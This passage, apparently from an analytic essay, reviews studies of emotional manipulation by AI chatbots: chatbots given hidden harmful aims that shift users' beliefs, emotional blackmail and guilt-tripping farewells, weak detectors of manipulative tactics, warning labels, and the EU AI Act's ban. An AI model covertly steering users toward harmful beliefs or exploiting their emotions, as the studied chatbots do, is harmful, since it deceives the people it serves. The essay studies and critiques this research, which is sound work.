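These scores are hard to interpret because of the judge's instructions. Yue and colleagues told the judge to count even one extra empathetic sentence as manipulation if the model planned it, and not to give a zero lightly. By this standard, a doctor manipulates her patient if she decides to say "I know this is frightening" before reading out a test result, though thinking about how to be kind is ordinary tact. The same sentence may well be part of a manipulation if she says it to make the patient more willing to accept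 a useless cure, but that is because of her purpose rather than the planning.

The definitions of the strategies also differ in whether they require an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Excessive flattery involves unrealistic praise or false sympathy, so its definition comes close to requiring this. Emotional blackmail includes implying that someone's family will suffer if he doesn't follow the advice, and the definition doesn't exclude cases where this is true. A doctor who tells a father that his smoking in the car is harming his daughter could meet that description.

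To check the AI judge, 14 people scored 1,680 of the conversations. Because some used much more of the scale than others, the researchers standardised each person's scores. The standardised scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the AI judge's, which means the two sets shared only about a fifth of their variation. Yue and colleagues nevertheless consider this strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

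Yue and colleagues also report that simulated users resisted less when manipulation scores were higher, and that emotional blackmail was the strategy most closely associated with low resistance. These results are weak evidence about how people respond, because the researchers had instructed the simulated user to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the model targeted one of the user's weaknesses, and the same AI judge scored both manipulation and resistance.

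### Real people and changed beliefs

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied real users. Their classification of manipulation, PUPPET, separates the identification question (whether an influence is manipulative) from the evaluation question (whether it is right or wrong). They treat benefit to the user as part of the evaluation question.

They describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. They attribute part of this idea to Noggle, saying he sees manipulation as covert influence that bypasses reason. Noggle discusses that view in his encyclopedia entry, but neither of his own accounts requires the influence to be covert or to bypass reason.

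Shen and colleagues' list of manipulative tactics includes appeals to fear, guilt, anger, pity and hope. An appeal to pity means telling a vivid story about a particular person, and an appeal to hope means describing an inspiring future to motivate positive action. Neither description requires the emotion to be unfitting. Sojourner Truth's speech would qualify as an appeal to anger. Shen and colleagues also consider whether the influencer has a hidden aim and exploits a weakness, so an emotional tactic isn't necessarily enough to make an appeal manipulative. But because they don't require every feature to be present, they have no clear way to exclude an honest speech that moves people.

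In one experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for advice on an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the condition, the chatbot had a hidden aim that was harmful, one that was helpful, or none. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved by about 16 points on average, in either direction. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim were about twice as likely to move towards the belief it was promoting.

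The researchers then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulative language to these conversations. The results were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated reliably with the change, at just 0.14. Language models' direct predictions of the change correlated with the actual change at 0.38 to 0.46.

This counts less against the detectors than it may seem. If a patient laughs off his doctor's lie, his beliefs haven't changed, but the doctor still tried to manipulate him. A good argument can also change someone's mind without manipulating them. One statement in the experiment was that AI tools in education can benefit learning. That may well be true, so someone who comes to agree with it hasn't necessarily moved away from any ideal. A change of belief shows that a conversation had an effect, but not whether the person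 had good grounds for the change.

People also find it hard to agree on what is manipulative. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating about a third of the time for how manipulative a conversation was, and about three quarters of the time for whether the chatbot was pursuing a hidden aim. A hidden aim may therefore be easier to recognise than manipulation itself, but 17 conversations are too few to be sure.

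Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation by its hidden aim alone, as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from her. This covers the clinic's chatbot if patients don't know it exists to fill places. It would also cover a chatbot that secretly tries to get lonely people to ring their friends. It would not cover an open guilt trip, which is also a difficulty for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition.

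To warn users about manipulative tactics during a conversation, Smith and colleagues needed a way to identify the tactics. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly more often than chance. The researchers therefore had the manipulative chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply and used its plan as the label. This works in a laboratory, but a company manipulating its users would be unlikely to provide such a plan.

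### How much of the persuasion is emotional

None of these experiments isolates the effect of emotion. That would require comparing chatbots that pursue the same aim and give the same information, but differ in whether they appeal to feelings. An experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, which Shen and colleagues summarise, comes closer. Participants made financial and emotional decisions with the help of a chatbot that had a hidden aim. It moved them towards harmful options almost as effectively with the aim alone as when the researchers also gave it explicit psychological strategies. This suggests that a list of forbidden emotional tactics would miss a good deal of harmful influence. It doesn't show that feelings were unimportant, because the chatbot may have used emotional appeals without being told to.

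Smith and colleagues' main experiment also suggests that the hidden aim matters. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was trying to promote a harmful belief. About half received a warning after its third reply. From then on, they could see labels on manipulative replies and open an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve. People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with them.

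People who think manipulation depends on being hidden would expect this large difference. But the labels revealed both the tactic and the aim, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Their effects might be very different. If a label on the doctor's photograph said only that it was meant to frighten the patient, he could reasonably answer that he ought to be frightened. If it said that a clinic was paying the doctor for each enrolment, he would have a reason to check what she had told him.

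People might also have distrusted anything that carried a warning. They rated the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7 with the labels and 5.0 without them. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the same labels would make people distrust honest advice.

The result raises a problem for the control test. The labels gave people a reason to resist, and on average most of the influence disappeared, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have relied mainly on emotions that people couldn't control. The people who saw no labels could presumably have resisted about as well, but they didn't know they had a reason to. They were in much the same position as Helen, who didn't know what the doctors had said.

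Even with the labels, people confronted the chatbot about its motives in only about 5 per cent of their messages. In about 40 per cent, they simply carried on with the conversation. The more often people did this, the further they tended to move towards the harmful belief, but perhaps those who did it most already found the advice convincing.

### What the law counts

De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit existing legal definitions. They refer to the European Union's AI Act and the ban it places on "subliminal" techniques. A plea that appears in full on the screen isn't subliminal in any ordinary sense. However, Article 5 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, also covers techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. For the ban to apply, all of these conditions have to hold:

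1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Parts of this rule resemble the philosophical tests. A false belief or a panic could each impair an informed decision, so the second condition partly covers the concerns behind both the ideal-conditions test and the control test. The third is close to Goodin's condition that manipulation goes against what the target would have decided without interference. The fourth, like the benefit test, is about harm. But the Act uses harm to decide which manipulative techniques to forbid, not which techniques are manipulative. A developer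 could therefore manipulate people without breaking this rule.

A user who stays for another minute and a half after saying goodbye because a chatbot has made her feel sorry for it hasn't suffered significant harm. If this happened every night and she became exhausted or cut herself off from her friends, the case for applying the ban would be much stronger, but De Freitas and colleagues have no evidence about that. Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This could matter for children who use companion apps, though it too requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

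The clinic's chatbot would be a harder case, assuming its course is free and works. It deceives the smoker about something central to his decision, and he might not have joined otherwise. Whether the ban applies then depends on whether weeks of needless terror count as significant harm. Harm would be much easier to show if the chatbot sold him a useless cure and he went on smoking.

The United States Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has used a broader definition. De Freitas and colleagues quote a 2022 report by its staff that describes dark patterns, or manipulative designs, as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy". On this description, a company might do something objectionable even if its customers lose very little. The farewells fit this description more easily, though it still needs explaining how a line that people can ignore impairs their autonomy.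 Participants in the final farewell experiment gave low ratings when asked whether the company deserved to be sued, averaging 37 out of 100 for the chatbot that grabbed the user's arm and 17 for the neutral reply.

### Instructions to the model

Developers can also instruct a model directly. Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to give complete and objective information, respect the user's autonomy, and avoid implicit guidance and emotional intervention. Its score for emotional blackmail fell by about 1 point out of 10, and its score for making users dependent fell by 1.4. When they told it to pursue a particular outcome, such as prolonging the conversation, both scores rose. For GPT-5.4, neither kind of instruction much changed how well the simulated users resisted.

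Some of DeepSeek's other scores went up under the cautious instructions, including the one for hiding a preference behind apparent neutrality. Yue and colleagues suggest the model may have been expressing itself more carefully. If so, the judge was penalising it for the neutrality the researchers had asked for.

An instruction to avoid emotional intervention also forbids too much. A smoker with early lung disease might ask a chatbot whether he needs to stop. If it gives him the true figures in a tone that makes them sound unimportant, he may be less afraid than he should be. A better instruction would let the chatbot convey how serious the danger is, but forbid it from frightening him more than the facts warrant or using his fear for a hidden purpose.
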